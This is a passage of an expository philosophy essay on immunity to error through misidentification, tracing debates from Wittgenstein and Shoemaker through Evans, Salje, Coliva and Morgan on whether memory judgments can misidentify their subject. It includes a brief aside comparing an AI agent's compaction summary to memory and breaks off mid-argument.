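# Immunity to error through misidentification in memory and in agents' written summaries

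## What it means to be immune to misidentifying oneself

Immunity to error through misidentification is a property of certain judgments, most famously of judgments people make about themselves. Someone who makes such a judgment can be wrong, but cannot be right that something is true of somebody and wrong only about who it is. The idea goes back to notes Ludwig Wittgenstein dictated in the 1930s, and the name comes from a 1968 paper by the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Philosophers still disagree about whether judgments from memory have this property.

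Suppose a woman judges "I was on that ship". She might judge this because she remembers the deck moving under her and the coast going out of sight, or because she remembers no voyage but has found her name on an old passenger list. If she relies on the list, she may know that someone was on the ship and be wrong only in thinking that it was she, since the passenger may have been a cousin with the same name. It seems she cannot make that mistake if she relies on her memory. She may still misremember, since she may have been on a river ferry or dreamed the whole thing. But it would be very odd for her to say, going by her memory alone, that she clearly recalls someone being on that ship and wonders whether it was her.

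Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, drew the same contrast between two reports from memory. Suppose a man says he remembers John shouting that Johnson should be impeached. Even if his memory is as complete as a memory can be, the man who shouted could have been John's double. If he instead says he remembers shouting it himself, he may misremember the incident, but if his memory of it is full and accurate, he cannot be mistaken in thinking that he was the one shouting. Shoemaker also distinguishes remembering the past from inferring it from present evidence such as diaries and photographs. The passenger list is evidence of this kind.

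### Wittgenstein's two uses of "I"

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein distinguishes the use of "I" or "my" "as object", as in "My arm is broken" and "I have a bump on my forehead", from its use "as subject", as in "I have toothache" and "I think it will rain". The object cases involve recognizing a particular person, which can go wrong. After an accident, a man might feel a pain in his arm, see a broken arm at his side and think it is his when it is his neighbor's. He might also look in a mirror and mistake a bump on his neighbor's forehead for one on his own. Saying that he has toothache doesn't involve recognizing anyone, and Wittgenstein thought it nonsensical to ask him whether he is sure that he is the one in pain. Wittgenstein compares the possibility of error in the object cases to failing to score in pinball, which the game allows for, whereas he thinks that mistaking the owner of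 one's own toothache is not a move in the game at all.

Wittgenstein also made a stronger claim, that someone who says "I am in pain" is no more talking about a particular person than someone who moans. Elizabeth Anscombe went further in 1975, denying that "I" ever refers to anything and comparing it to the "it" in "it's raining". In their survey of the debate, *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, Coliva and Palmira (2024) treat Anscombe's view as a last resort. It does seem unnecessary, because a word can refer without any act of recognition. Someone who points at a fish can use "that" to refer to it without recognizing it as any fish in particular, and Shoemaker held that "I" refers in the same way.

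Scholars also disagree about whether the distinction was Wittgenstein's own view. Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, denies that his work contains any version of the immunity thesis. A reply, *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, defends the usual reading because he makes the point about toothache directly, with no sign that he is describing what someone else is tempted to say. The text supports the reply better, but the later debate could continue even if Wiseman were right, since it mostly uses Shoemaker's definition.

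Wittgenstein listed "The wind blows my hair about" among the uses of "I" or "my" as object, where misidentification is possible. But Wright (2012), in *Reflections on François Recanati's 'Immunity to error through misidentification'*, imagines someone making this sort of judgment blindfolded, from the sound and the feeling on face and scalp, and finds no room for the thought that the hair is somebody else's. So whether a judgment is immune depends on how the person comes to make it, not on whether it concerns a mental or a bodily fact.

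### The definition

Shoemaker stated his 1968 definition for sentences of the form "a is F". Such a statement is open to error through misidentification, relative to the term "a", if the following can happen. The speaker knows some particular thing to be F. The speaker then wrongly asserts "a is F", and does so "because, and only because" of a mistaken belief that this thing is what "a" refers to. The word "only" matters, since it confines the fault to one place: everything else the speaker believes about the case may be in order. Later writers apply the definition to judgments as well as statements, because a thought that nobody utters can go wrong in the same way. For the first person and the past tense, it gives this condition:

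> A judgment "I was F" is immune to error through misidentification, relative to its grounds, if whoever makes it cannot know from those grounds that someone was F and be wrong only in thinking that they were that someone.

Recanati (2024), in *IEM explained*, suggests testing whether a judgment is immune to error through misidentification ("immunity" for short) by asking what the person would fall back on if challenged. Someone who thinks she sees the cat on the mat, and then learns that the cat is in the kitchen, will fall back on "some animal is on the mat, and I took it for the cat". If a judgment has immunity, the person has no such claim to fall back on.

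A judgment is immune only relative to its grounds, so "I am wearing a watch" can be immune on one basis and vulnerable on another. *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity* (Howell 2007) uses this example. If I feel the band tight around my wrist, I may be mistaking a bracelet for a watch, but I can hardly know from that feeling that someone is wearing a watch and wonder who. If I glance down in a crowd and see a watch on a wrist, the wrist may belong to someone else.

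Shoemaker's rule is that a judgment based on memory keeps whatever immunity the original judgment had. He describes a man who says that he blushed at a remark because he remembers seeing someone blush in a mirror and taking that person to be himself. The man may remember the scene perfectly and still be wrong, because the person in the mirror may have been his twin. When the woman felt the swell on deck and thought "I am on a ship", she could not have mistaken another person for herself, so her later judgment "I was on a ship" is also safe from that error. If she instead remembers a home movie in which she took a child at the rail for herself, her later judgment is as open to the error as the earlier one was.

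Coliva and Palmira take the "grounds" of a judgment to be whatever explains why the person makes it. These writers do not require grounds to be premises that the person consciously runs through. Someone may see at once that Alice is reading a novel, without any sense of reasoning, and still answer, if asked, that a person is reading it and that the person is Alice.

Immunity also doesn't make a judgment infallible. In Recanati's example, a tourist opens a hotel window in Paris and says "I see the Eiffel Tower". She may be hallucinating, or looking at some other monument. Morgan (2018), in *Thinking About The Body As Subject*, notes that a person may mistake an itch for a pain, although "I am in pain" is the standard example of an immune judgment. These are errors of predication, which concern what happened or what the property was. Morgan adds that if immunity and infallibility were the same,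 nobody would have needed the newer and more complicated notion of immunity.

Howell warns against a different confusion, between immunity and the guaranteed reference of "I". The word always refers to whoever uses it, and anyone who understands the word knows this. This is true even in judgments that are vulnerable to misidentification. For example, a man who mistakes another man for his own reflection may think "I am wearing an excellent suit". His "I" refers to him, and he knows that it does, but he has misidentified the wearer of the suit.

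### The step that can fail

Wright sets out the structure of a vulnerable judgment with the help of an aunt. Walking in Washington Square Park, he sees a tall woman in the distance in an enormous red hat, takes her for his Aunt Lillian, and judges that his aunt is wearing an extraordinary hat. The judgment rests on two others:

1. That woman is wearing an extraordinary hat. (*b* is F)
2. My Aunt Lillian is that woman. (*a* is *b*)
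3. So my Aunt Lillian is wearing an extraordinary hat. (*a* is F)

If the first line is true and the second false, he is right about the hat but attributes it to the wrong person. The passenger list example has the same structure: the passenger entered under this name was on the ship; I am that passenger; so I was on the ship. When the judgment is about oneself, the middle line is an *identification component*, a belief of the form "I am that person".

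The conclusion can be true even when the middle line is false. McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, describes someone who sees Lisa's lookalike gazing at a barn and concludes that Lisa sees a barn. The conclusion is true only by luck, because the real Lisa happens to be looking at a barn elsewhere. The woman with the list could also be right by luck, if she had sailed on the same ship as her cousin and the clerk had left her off the list.

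Wright holds that a judgment is immune when its grounds contain no such middle line. He calls this the Simple Account and traces it to Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Wright thinks that people in these cases don't identify themselves at all, rather than doing so extremely well, and his blindfold examples show why. If I grope about, take hold of a raised arm and judge that it is yours, my evidence shows that someone's arm is up, and I need a further reason to think that person is you. When I feel my own arm raised, I don't first learn that an arm is raised and then work out whose it is.

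On this account, immunity is fairly common and isn't specific to judgments about the self. "You are standing very close" has it when said from observation. So does a calculation that a certain number has certain prime factors, if the calculation uses a single description of that number throughout. Howell concludes that immunity cannot be what distinguishes the first-person point of view, and on this evidence he seems to be right. Recanati accepts the Simple Account but objects that it does not explain *why* some judgments can do without the middle line. His own explanation for bodily feeling is that its function is to inform a subject about that same subject, which settles whom the experience concerns before any question of identity comes up. Philosophers dispute whether memory judgments do without the middle line or tacitly rely on it.

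### Getting wrong which thing it is

In the cases so far, someone picks out an individual (the woman in the hat, the man in the mirror) and confuses that individual with another. James Pryor argued in 1999 that there is another kind of error, which he called which-misidentification, or *wh-misidentification* for short. In his example, which McGlynn quotes, a man smells skunk in his garden and sees several animals rummaging. None has a skunk's white stripes, but he believes that some skunks lack them. He goes closer, sniffs, and decides that the smallest animal is a skunk. In fact there are several skunks in the garden, but the smallest animal is not one of them.

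The smell gave him good grounds for thinking that *something* in the garden was a skunk, but it did not acquaint him with any particular skunk that he could mistake for the small animal. He went wrong in moving from "something is a skunk" to "this is a skunk", because he picked the wrong animal. Pryor defines this kind of error by three conditions. First, the person's grounds offer knowledge that something is F. Second, partly on those grounds, he believes, or takes himself to be justified in believing, that *a* is F. Third, *a* is not F, and the grounds offer that knowledge only because they derive from something else that is F.

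Shoemaker described a similar mistake in a 1970 footnote. Jones says "You are a fool" to somebody, and a bystander wrongly thinks Jones is talking to him. The bystander knows that Jones called someone a fool, but doesn't know of any particular person that Jones

called that person a fool. Shoemaker declined to count this as error through misidentification. Pryor in effect does count it, and regards immunity to this sort of mistake, wh-misidentification, as more basic. He argues that a judgment immune to wh-misidentification must also be immune to confusion between known individuals, but not vice versa.

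Annalisa Coliva does not accept that the skunk case is a separate kind. She argues that it contains a middle line after all, "this animal is the animal responsible for the smell". The second half of that identity is a description rather than a thought about an animal the man has already singled out, but she considers this difference superficial. McGlynn replies with an example of Wright's, in which a man lost in the desert finds footprints, takes them for his own and concludes that he is going round in circles. The prints show that someone has passed, and the man wrongly thinks he is that person. Coliva and Palmira answer that it is hard to see how he could reach his conclusion without believing that he is the person who made the prints. Their answer is strong for the footprints but fits the skunks less well, because the smell may come from several of them at once. In that case no single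 animal is "the" one responsible, though the man could still believe that one was. The distinction is worth keeping, at least as a warning that grounds can support "someone did this" without singling out any particular person.

### In every possible case, or only as things stand

The "cannot" in "cannot be mistaken about who" has a stronger and a weaker sense. A judgment has *logical* immunity if the error does not occur in any possible case, and only *de facto* immunity if the error is possible but does not occur in actual circumstances. Morgan, in *Memory without identity*, likens the weaker status to the Moon's immunity from the spread of Covid-19, since nobody catches it there but nothing about the Moon makes infection impossible. Morgan would rather not call the weaker status immunity, but says the choice of word matters little.

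Most participants in the debate consider "I am in pain", said from feeling the pain, logically immune. Memory is more disputed. Shoemaker thought that a person could in principle have *quasi-memory*, a state like remembering except that the past experience behind it may have been someone else's, so he allowed memory only de facto immunity. Evans and Morgan maintain that its immunity is logical. Coliva and Palmira point out that the distinction between logical and de facto immunity applies to both sorts of misidentification, so a judgment might be logically immune to confusion between known individuals but only de facto immune to the skunk-watcher's mistake. De facto immunity also lasts only as long as the arrangement that provides it. In human memory, that arrangement arises naturally because each brain stores the experiences of one person.

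Engineers do design the corresponding arrangement for a *language-model agent*. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model working on a task of many steps, with surrounding software, the *harness*, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, its *context window*. When a long task fills the window, the harness can replace the earlier history with a short text, a *compaction summary*, and the agent continues from there. The same model or a different one may have written the summary. Suppose the summary contains the line "I deleted the old log files", and the agent later reports that it deleted them. The question is whether the agent's grounds are then more like the woman's memory of the crossing or more like her passenger list.

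## The imagined memory transplant and Evans's reply

Shoemaker's case against the logical immunity of memory rests on quasi-memory. Gareth Evans replied in *The Varieties of Reference* that a person with someone else's memory would have an illusion about their own past and no knowledge of anyone else's. Salje (2024), in *Remember me?*, agrees that the challenge fails, but thinks Evans's explanation is only one of several.

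### Remembering without the usual condition

Nobody alive remembers the Battle of Waterloo, however much they have read about it. To remember an event, a person must have experienced it, or known of it in some other direct way, when it happened. Shoemaker calls this the previous awareness condition, and he asks whether it reflects something fundamental about memory or only how we use the word "remember". Perhaps people could know other people's experiences in a way just like memory, and we would decline to call it "remembering".

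Paul Grice had argued in 1941 that the condition that people remember only their own experiences is more than a matter of wording. Salje attributes the opposite view to Shoemaker and says he was following a suggestion of Grice's, but the sentence she quotes describes the view Grice rejected. Shoemaker drops the condition, without first assuming that it is a matter of wording, and works out what would follow. Dropping it leaves quasi-memory, of which ordinary memory is the special case where the past experience was the person's own.

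Shoemaker also distinguishes remembering an action "from the inside", as the person who did it would, from remembering it as an onlooker would. As things are, a man who remembers from the inside shouting a slogan must have shouted it himself. If he only quasi-remembers it, another man may have shouted it, and he can be wrong about who did even if his recall is fully accurate. He might also quasi-remember his own shout as an onlooker would and fail to realize that it was his.

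This argument fits a correction Shoemaker made to his 1968 paper, which had attributed immunity to peculiarities of the word "I". By 1970 he thought this was a mistake, because people can refer to themselves in other ways. If Charles de Gaulle says "De Gaulle intends to remove France from NATO", using the name for himself, he can't have mistaken someone else's intention for his own, even if he is wrong about his name. So the immunity comes from how the speaker knows what he says, and a different way of knowing could lack it even if "I" kept its present meaning.

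At first Shoemaker requires only that a quasi-memory match somebody's past experience. People would learn almost nothing from such quasi-memories. Someone who quasi-remembers a stone rolling down a hill might have the top half of the scene from one observer and the bottom half from another, and the two observers might have watched different stones on different hills. So Shoemaker also requires that the past experience caused the quasi-memory, in much the way that experiences cause ordinary memories. An investigator could then trace a quasi-memory to a particular event and person. If these causal chains never branched or merged, every quasi-memory would be an ordinary memory, and Shoemaker presumes that this is true of the actual world.

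He shows how they might be otherwise by imagining that people store memories in their blood, in a chemical code, so that a patient who receives a transfusion sometimes acquires a few of the donor's memories from the inside. The transfusion doesn't change who the patient is or who did the remembered things, so if the patient relies on one of these memories to say "I did that", he is wrong about who did it. Shoemaker thinks the patient would be entitled to presume that any given memory was his own, since his own memories would outnumber those from any one donor. But that presumption could be false, and immunity was supposed to make this kind of error impossible.

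So memory has only de facto immunity, though Shoemaker adds that the error would be very different from ordinary misidentification. Someone who wrongly reports that John saw a canary has mistaken another man for John, either at the time or later, when recalling what the man looked like. The transfusion patient has not relied on anyone's appearance. If his judgment has a faulty basis, it is the belief that the causal chain behind his memory did not branch. Some later defenders of Shoemaker argue that every memory judgment depends on an unspoken belief of this kind.

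Quasi-memory also had a use in the debate about personal identity. John Locke held, roughly, that I am the person who made a certain journey because I remember making it. In the eighteenth century Joseph Butler objected that this is circular, because a person can only remember experiences that were already their own. According to *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009), most philosophers who sympathize with Locke have accepted Butler's objection and looked for a similar theory that avoids it. Quasi-memory offers a way to do this, because one can establish that a person quasi-remembers an event without first establishing that it happened to them.

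Shoemaker was not sure how seriously to take worlds in which causal chains often branch. Suppose people regularly split in two, like amoebas, and a woman who remembers a cruel act from the inside learns that the other half remembers it just as well. Shoemaker found it incredible that learning this should relieve her of all remorse, even though neither half can claim to be the one person who did it. He took this to suggest that either our concept of a person or our concept of remorse would have to change in such a world.

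### Larry's memory of Barcelona

Splitting is an awkward test of immunity for another reason. Shoemaker thought it quite natural to say that both halves simply remember what the original person did, and then it's unclear that either of them has made a mistake. Salje uses an example without this problem, since it involves two men who had separate lives all along:

1. Earl visits the Sagrada Familia, the great church in Barcelona, and looks up at its colored windows. His brain stores a trace of the experience.
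2. Surgeons locate the scattered parts of Earl's brain that hold this trace, remove them and graft them onto Larry's brain.
3. Larry wakes up with vivid impressions of sunlight streaming through high windows in the Sagrada Familia. He has never been to Barcelona.
4. Going by these impressions, he judges "I was in the Sagrada Familia".

Larry seems to know that someone was in the Sagrada Familia and to be wrong only in thinking it was him. That would be error through misidentification, and one possible case is enough to show that memory is not logically immune to it. The example resembles the blood transfusion because nearly all of Larry's memories are his own and only one came from outside.

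Marya Schechtman's view of memory gives a reason to doubt that the surgeons could move a memory in this way. She holds that what a memory is about depends partly on its place in a person's wider psychology, so a memory moved into a stranger must lose some of its content. *Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to Schechtman and two other critics, answers that the content of a mental state depends on the person's relations to their physical and social surroundings. Even if Schechtman is right, the example probably still works. Larry's memory may lack whatever the visit meant to Earl, but Shoemaker needs only enough content for "I was in the Sagrada Familia".

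Similar thought experiments work for much more than memory. Morgan imagines someone whose nerves are connected to another person's body, so that he seems to feel his own knees crossed because the other person's are. Someone could likewise seem to see a tree in front of her because she receives signals from another person's eyes. If Larry's error is one of misidentification, these errors presumably are too, and no judgment about one's own body or surroundings has logical immunity. Evans had reason to resist this conclusion because he held, against Shoemaker, that judgments about one's own bodily states can also be immune, as *Self-Identification and Self-Reference* notes.

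### An illusion about oneself

Evans could accept that the surgery is possible, but he disputes the description of what Larry gets from it. Shoemaker had defined a kind of state that may derive from someone else's experience, but this definition, in words that Salje quotes, "leaves the question of the content of memory states quite untouched". Evans thought that an apparent memory of doing something is always an apparent memory of *oneself* doing it. On this view, Larry has an impression of having looked up at the windows himself, rather than an impression of some visitor looking up at them, to which he adds the belief that he was the visitor.

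If so, the impression is false and Larry has made an error of predication. He is wrong about what happened to him, just as he would be if he had dreamed the visit. His judgment has no identification component, so he can't have misidentified anyone. The surgeons have given him an illusion about his own past, and even if they produced such illusions systematically, he would not gain any knowledge of Earl's past.

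This view of what memories are like is plausible, and even philosophers who think memory judgments can involve misidentification have tended to accept it. It may be too strong to say that an apparent memory *must* be of oneself, since Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient who accurately remembered scenes from his past but had no sense that they were his. Even if the view is right, it doesn't settle the dispute, because Shoemaker could grant that Larry's impression is as of his own past and still maintain that it lets Larry know that someone was in the Sagrada Familia.

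Evans has a separate argument against this, which Morgan reconstructs. Suppose Larry learns only that he has never been to Barcelona. It's unlikely to occur to him that he has someone else's memory. He will more naturally suppose that he dreamed the visit or saw the windows in a film. If the idea did occur to him, he might correctly conclude that someone was in the Sagrada Familia, but his impression gives him no reason to prefer this explanation to the others. Evans calls such a judgment a shot in the dark, meaning that it is true but is not knowledge. By contrast, if the woman with the passenger list learns that she was not on the ship, she can still say that some passenger with her name was, because the list already supported that.

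James Pryor, who thinks memory judgments are open to wh-misidentification, concedes this point. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, seems to reject it, since she holds that one can infer from a quasi-memory of doing something that somebody did it. But the two views are compatible if they concern different people. Someone who *knows* that a state is a quasi-memory can make the inference, because a quasi-memory by definition comes from somebody's experience. Larry would know this only if the surgeons had told him. He would then be relying on what they said as well as his impression, whereas Evans was talking about the impression alone.

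A world in which memory grafts are common is a harder case for Evans, because someone there who guesses that an apparent memory came from another person will usually be right. Morgan replies that usually being right is not enough for knowledge, because the same reasoning would deprive "I am in pain" of its immunity. He imagines a man who often mistakes an itch for a pain, and whose itches nearly always occur because someone else is in pain. If this man guessed that someone else was in pain, he would usually be right too. But hardly anyone would conclude that people can feel a pain and be wrong about whose it is.

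In a later paper, Morgan notes that "a shot in the dark" could mean either that the guess is a fluke or that it's unreasonable from the person's own point of view. If grafts were common, Larry's guess would be less of a fluke, and if he also knew how common they were, it would be reasonable. Morgan replies that we can add the same details to the story of the itch, so memory is no worse than introspection in this respect.

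The two stories are less alike than this suggests. The man with the itch has no accurate impression of the other person's pain, since he feels an itch, whereas Larry could draw the windows accurately. When someone is right in that much detail about what happened, it is more natural to say that he is wrong about whom it happened to. So Evans's reply is convincing for Larry as Salje describes him but weaker for a world in which everyone knows about grafts. Even there, Larry would be relying on his general knowledge of grafts as well as his impression, and it isn't clear that an error based on the two together counts against memory.

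### Who is thinking Larry's thought

Salje thinks that Evans conflates the claim that Larry's memory presents its subject in a first-person way, or is "me-ish", as she puts it, with the claim that the memory is *about* Larry. She accepts the first claim, which Larry could confirm by introspection. But whether the memory is about Larry depends on whom "I" refers to in his thought, and he can't find that out by introspection.

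Like many philosophers, Salje adopts the rule that a first-person thought refers to whoever thinks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, Evans instead modeled "I" on "here", and held that the sources of information behind immune judgments are the same ones that control a person's idea of themselves. Salje sets his theory aside because few people now hold it, so a follower of Evans could reject her argument at this point.

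The rule seems to settle the matter in Larry's favor, but philosophers word it in different ways. Some say that "I" refers to whoever *produced* the thought, others to whoever *uses* the first-person concept or *controls* its production. In ordinary life the wording makes no difference. John Campbell found a use for such distinctions in his work on thought insertion, a delusion in which people with schizophrenia believe that some of the thoughts in their minds come from someone else. It sounds contradictory to have a thought that isn't one's own. Campbell removes the contradiction by distinguishing two ways of owning a thought: being able to ascribe it to oneself, and having generated it. Salje divides the second of these in two, which gives three roles that a thinker can have:

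- The *entertainer* of a thought is the person who can immediately ascribe it to themselves by introspection.
- The *neural thinker* is the person whose brain physically sustains it.
- The *author* is the person who determined its content, through their own experiences, beliefs or reasoning.

Normally one person has all three roles, but in Larry's case they are split between different people. Something similar may happen when an AI agent reads a summary that a different model wrote.

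Larry is the entertainer, since the impressions occur in his stream of consciousness. According to Salje, the author is Earl, because his visit gave the memory its content. It's harder to say who the neural thinker is. Salje assumes that the grafted tissue mainly sustains the memory, so the answer depends on whose tissue it is. If a brain consists of whatever works together inside one skull, the tissue now belongs to Larry. But one might think it is still Earl's, because he grew it, and Salje suggests imagining that Earl has only lent it until the experiment is over. Or perhaps neither man is its sole owner, just as there may be no single right answer to whether a transplanted heart still belongs to the donor.

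| Who counts as the thinker | Whom Larry's "I" refers to | "I was in the Sagrada Familia" |
|---|---|---|
| The entertainer | Larry | False |
| The neural thinker, if the tissue is now Larry's | Larry | False |
| The neural thinker, if the tissue is still Earl's | Earl | True |
| The neural thinker, if neither man is its sole owner | No one person | False, or neither true nor false |
| The author | Earl | True |

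Salje argues that Larry avoids misidentification in every row of the table, though for different reasons. If "I" refers to Larry, Evans is right that Larry has made an error of predication and that his grounds involve no identification. If "I" refers to Earl, Larry has made no error, because Earl really was in the Sagrada Familia. This result is strange because it means Larry can have a first-person thought about somebody else. If "I" refers to no one in particular, Larry's judgment is defective, but he still hasn't misidentified anyone, because misidentification requires referring to one person when the fact he knows concerns another, and he hasn't referred to anyone in particular.

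Salje concludes that immunity doesn't always have the same explanation. She is cautious about treating the immunity of memory, as philosophers often have, as a sign that in remembering we know ourselves directly, as ourselves. A judgment might also be immune because of some peculiarity in how "I" refers. She thinks all three roles belong to the concept "I", because people formed it in circumstances where the roles always went together. She therefore doesn't choose between them, and thinks there may be no fact about whom Larry's "I" refers to.

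### Problems with Salje's argument

If Larry's "I" refers to Earl, his judgment is free of misidentification, but he will mix up two people as soon as he uses it. Suppose he thinks "I was in the Sagrada Familia", then "I am in bed seven", and concludes that the patient in bed seven has been to the Sagrada Familia. The first "I" refers to Earl and the second to Larry, so both premises are true but the conclusion is false. A nurse who wrote it down would be attributing Earl's visit to Larry. Salje accepts this consequence in a note: people can normally count on "I" to keep the same referent throughout a piece of reasoning, but Larry cannot.

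It is also doubtful that Earl is the author of Larry's judgment. Psychologists agree that people partly reconstruct what they remember. The brain keeps fragments of an event, often only the gist, and the person remembering combines them with things they have learned since, influenced by their mood and surroundings. John Sutton suggests that remembering may be "influences all the way down". So Larry must supply a good deal of what he seems to remember. Salje replies that this affects only the details. Larry's judgment is just that he was in the Sagrada Familia, and she says this content depends entirely on Earl's visit and the trace it left.

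Salje's reply works for the building, as long as the trace is rich enough. If it preserved only colored light and a high ceiling, Larry might have recognized the Sagrada Familia from photographs and supplied the place himself. Salje could avoid this by adding detail to the trace. It's harder to explain why the "I" should come from Earl. Klein and Nichols propose that one component of memory delivers the remembered scene and another generates the sense that it is one's own. If the second component operates during recall, then the first-person part of the memory comes from Larry, and that is the part that matters for whom the memory is about.

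A thought can also depend on someone's experience without that person being its author, just as a newspaper report of a burglary depends on what the burglar did but is written by someone else. Salje introduces the author as the person whose "recent mental history" gave the thought its content, and the recent history behind a judgment made in a hospital bed is largely Larry's. If Larry is the author, "I" refers to Earl only on the view that the grafted tissue is still Earl's.

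A more serious problem is that Salje gives two different accounts of what Larry's impression supports. When she takes "I" to refer to Larry, she says that his grounds entitled him only to judgments about himself, so he has not misidentified anyone. But when she takes "I" to refer to no one in particular, she says that the same impression seems to support the claim that someone was in the Sagrada Familia, and she rules out misidentification because "I" has no referent.

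Larry has the same experience whether or not "I" refers to him. If that experience supports "someone was there" when "I" has no referent, it should also do so when "I" refers to Larry. In that case he knows that someone was there and is wrong only in thinking that it was him, as Shoemaker said. If the experience doesn't support "someone was there", Evans has already explained why Larry isn't misidentifying anyone, and the missing referent adds nothing to that explanation.

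Salje could answer that what an impression supports depends on its content, which changes with the referent of "I". But an impression in which "I" refers to nobody in particular seems, if anything, a poorer basis for concluding that someone was there. Her claim that immunity survives whomever "I" refers to holds only if Evans was right that Larry's impression, taken alone, doesn't let him know that someone was there. If Evans was wrong, her view that immunity can have more than one explanation could still be right, because the case in which "I" refers to Earl doesn't depend on this point.

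## Whether memory judgments rest on an unspoken identity

Many philosophers who side with Shoemaker accept Evans's point that people don't work out who did the things they remember. A woman who remembers the deck moving under her doesn't reason that someone was on a ship, that she is the person this memory comes from, and that she was therefore on a ship. But Annalisa Coliva, Crispin Wright, Manuel García-Carpintero and Christopher Peacocke have all defended views on which her judgment depends on that identity anyway, without her ever thinking of it. James Pryor defends Shoemaker differently, by treating a transplanted memory as a case of wh-misidentification, in which a person can go wrong without relying on any identity. In *Memory without identity*, Morgan argues that both defenses fail, for much the same reason.

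### What a judgment takes for granted

Wright imagines looking out of his window and seeing a jay in the crab apple tree. His reason for thinking it is there is that he can see it. He also believes that his eyes are working and that he is looking at the orchard, not a painting on the glass. These two beliefs are *background presuppositions* of his judgment. They are not among his reasons for it, but if he came to doubt either one, he could no longer rely on what he seemed to see.

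Philosophers disagree about what entitles someone to a presupposition. "Conservatives" think that Wright must be able to rule out the painted window before his experience can justify his belief. "Liberals" think it is enough that he has no reason to suspect one. Wright points out that conservatives cannot always demand separate evidence, because that evidence would have its own presuppositions, and so on without end. Liberals can hardly let him trust his eyes while he stays undecided about whether they work. On either view, people must sometimes be entitled to take things for granted.

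Judgments can take identities for granted. When Wright saw a tall woman far off in the park and took her for his aunt, he inferred that his aunt was wearing an extraordinary hat. If the woman were standing a few feet away, he would take her for his aunt at once, and it would be strained to say that he inferred anything. But she might be his aunt's twin, whom he has never heard of, and then he would be wrong about who is wearing the hat. Wright concludes that the Simple Account should be amended so that a judgment is immune only if it is neither based on an identity nor presupposes one.

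He thinks memory fails this stricter standard. Someone who relies on a memory presupposes that she is the person whose past actions caused it. She cannot confirm this from the memory, just as looking at the woman in the hat cannot rule out a twin. The memory could seem exactly the same even if the presupposition were false. Wright says the same about feeling that one's legs are crossed, since the feeling could in principle come from someone else's legs.

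If he is right, hardly any judgments about oneself are immune in every possible case, except those about one's present state of mind. Morgan worries that this would lend some support to the idea that the self is purely mental, because that would be one explanation of why we can misidentify ourselves as bodies but not as minds. Coliva thinks this does not follow, because a person can be aware of herself as a thinker and still be an animal with a body. Morgan agrees that it does not follow logically, but thinks that anyone who takes people to be animals would then need another explanation of why we can make one mistake but not the other.

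### One test for grounds and another for presuppositions

These philosophers use different tests for the two kinds of dependence:

- A proposition is among a person's *grounds* if she consciously reasoned from it, or if she would appeal to it when someone challenged her judgment. Asked why he thinks his aunt is wearing such a hat, Wright might say that the woman over there is his aunt and point to the hat.
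- A proposition is a *background presupposition* if she would have to give up her judgment once that proposition itself came into doubt, even if she would never have mentioned it. Wright's belief that nobody has painted his window is an example.

Morgan compares this to the difference between recalling the capital of Tuvalu and merely recognizing that "Funafuti" is correct when someone says it. Wright cautions that the test for grounds may count too many things as grounds, because people under challenge can come up with reasons they never relied on.

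If someone asks the woman how she knows she was on a ship, she will say that she remembers it. She won't add that she is the person from whose past the memory derives, so by the first test that identity is not among her grounds. But if someone gives her good reason to doubt the identity, she can't rationally go on believing, from memory, that she was on a ship, so by the second test it is a presupposition. In *Error through misidentification*, Coliva (2006) used a similar distinction to reconcile Evans's claim that memory judgments have no identity among their grounds with Shoemaker's claim that they depend on one.

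In *Stopping points*, Coliva (2016) adds that a presupposition can become a ground for a judgment. If Larry learned about his operation and still wanted to defend the judgment that he was in the Sagrada Familia, he would have to claim outright that he was the source of the memory. Coliva also insists that even people who misidentify themselves are thinking about themselves. If this holds for memory, Larry's "I" cannot refer to Earl, although Salje thought it might.

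The presupposition view also offers an explanation of de facto immunity. According to *De se thoughts and immunity to error through misidentification* (García-Carpintero, 2015), people are normally entitled to assume that their impressions come from their own bodies and pasts. If technology like that in the film *Avatar* let them receive impressions from other bodies, they would lose this entitlement and need evidence about where each impression came from.

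García-Carpintero himself points out a difficulty with the presupposition view. Suppose you see your wife across the street. She may have a double, but normally you are entitled to ignore that possibility. So "my wife is across the street" has the same structure as a memory judgment, but nobody thinks it is immune, even de facto. McGlynn had raised this objection against Coliva. García-Carpintero responds that a theory of immunity must also draw on what is special about first-person thought. So the presupposition view alone doesn't explain why memory seemed immune.

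### Pain, itches and a test that catches too much

Morgan objects that the test for presuppositions finds identities everywhere. Take any judgment that some thing *a* is F, and suppose that someone casts doubt on this identity:

> *a* is the thing whose being F is responsible for my judging that *a* is F.

Anyone who took the doubt seriously would have to withdraw the judgment. So by the test, every judgment about a particular thing presupposes an identity, and none is immune. That includes "I am in pain", said from feeling the pain, which the test's defenders regard as a clear case of immunity. Morgan made this objection in his earlier paper, where he said that their definition describes a status no judgment has.

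Morgan supports this point with a case from Joel Smith. A woman in pain presses a button that gives you a pain-like itch, and you judge "I am in pain". You are wrong, but someone is in pain, and her pain is the reason you made the judgment. Larry's case has the same structure, because someone visited the Sagrada Familia and that visit is the reason Larry judges that he did. If Larry has misidentified himself as the visitor, you have apparently misidentified yourself as the person in pain. Yet your mistake is an error of predication, and nobody thinks it refutes the immunity of introspection. Morgan sees no reason to hold memory to a stricter standard.

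Coliva's later paper holds that a toothache produced by activity in another person's brain would still belong to the person who felt it, since it would hurt her and she would try to get rid of it. So a person with a toothache needn't presuppose anything about where it comes from, whereas a person with a memory must presuppose that it comes from her own past. Coliva was not answering Morgan, but a defender of the test could use her point to limit it to identities about the source of an experience. "I am in pain" would then pass, and memory judgments would fail. This is a fair answer to the charge that every judgment fails the test, but it doesn't show that errors about the source of a memory are errors of *misidentification*.

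### The challenger's contribution

To explain where the test goes wrong, Morgan starts with the Warren Commission's investigation of President Kennedy's assassination. The Commission concluded that there was exactly one gunman and that he had no connection to any intelligence service or crime syndicate. Suppose you believe both conclusions, and then a critic you have good reason to trust tells you, "The person who shot Kennedy was really a CIA agent." You give up the belief that the gunman had no such connections, but you still have reason to believe that there was exactly one gunman.

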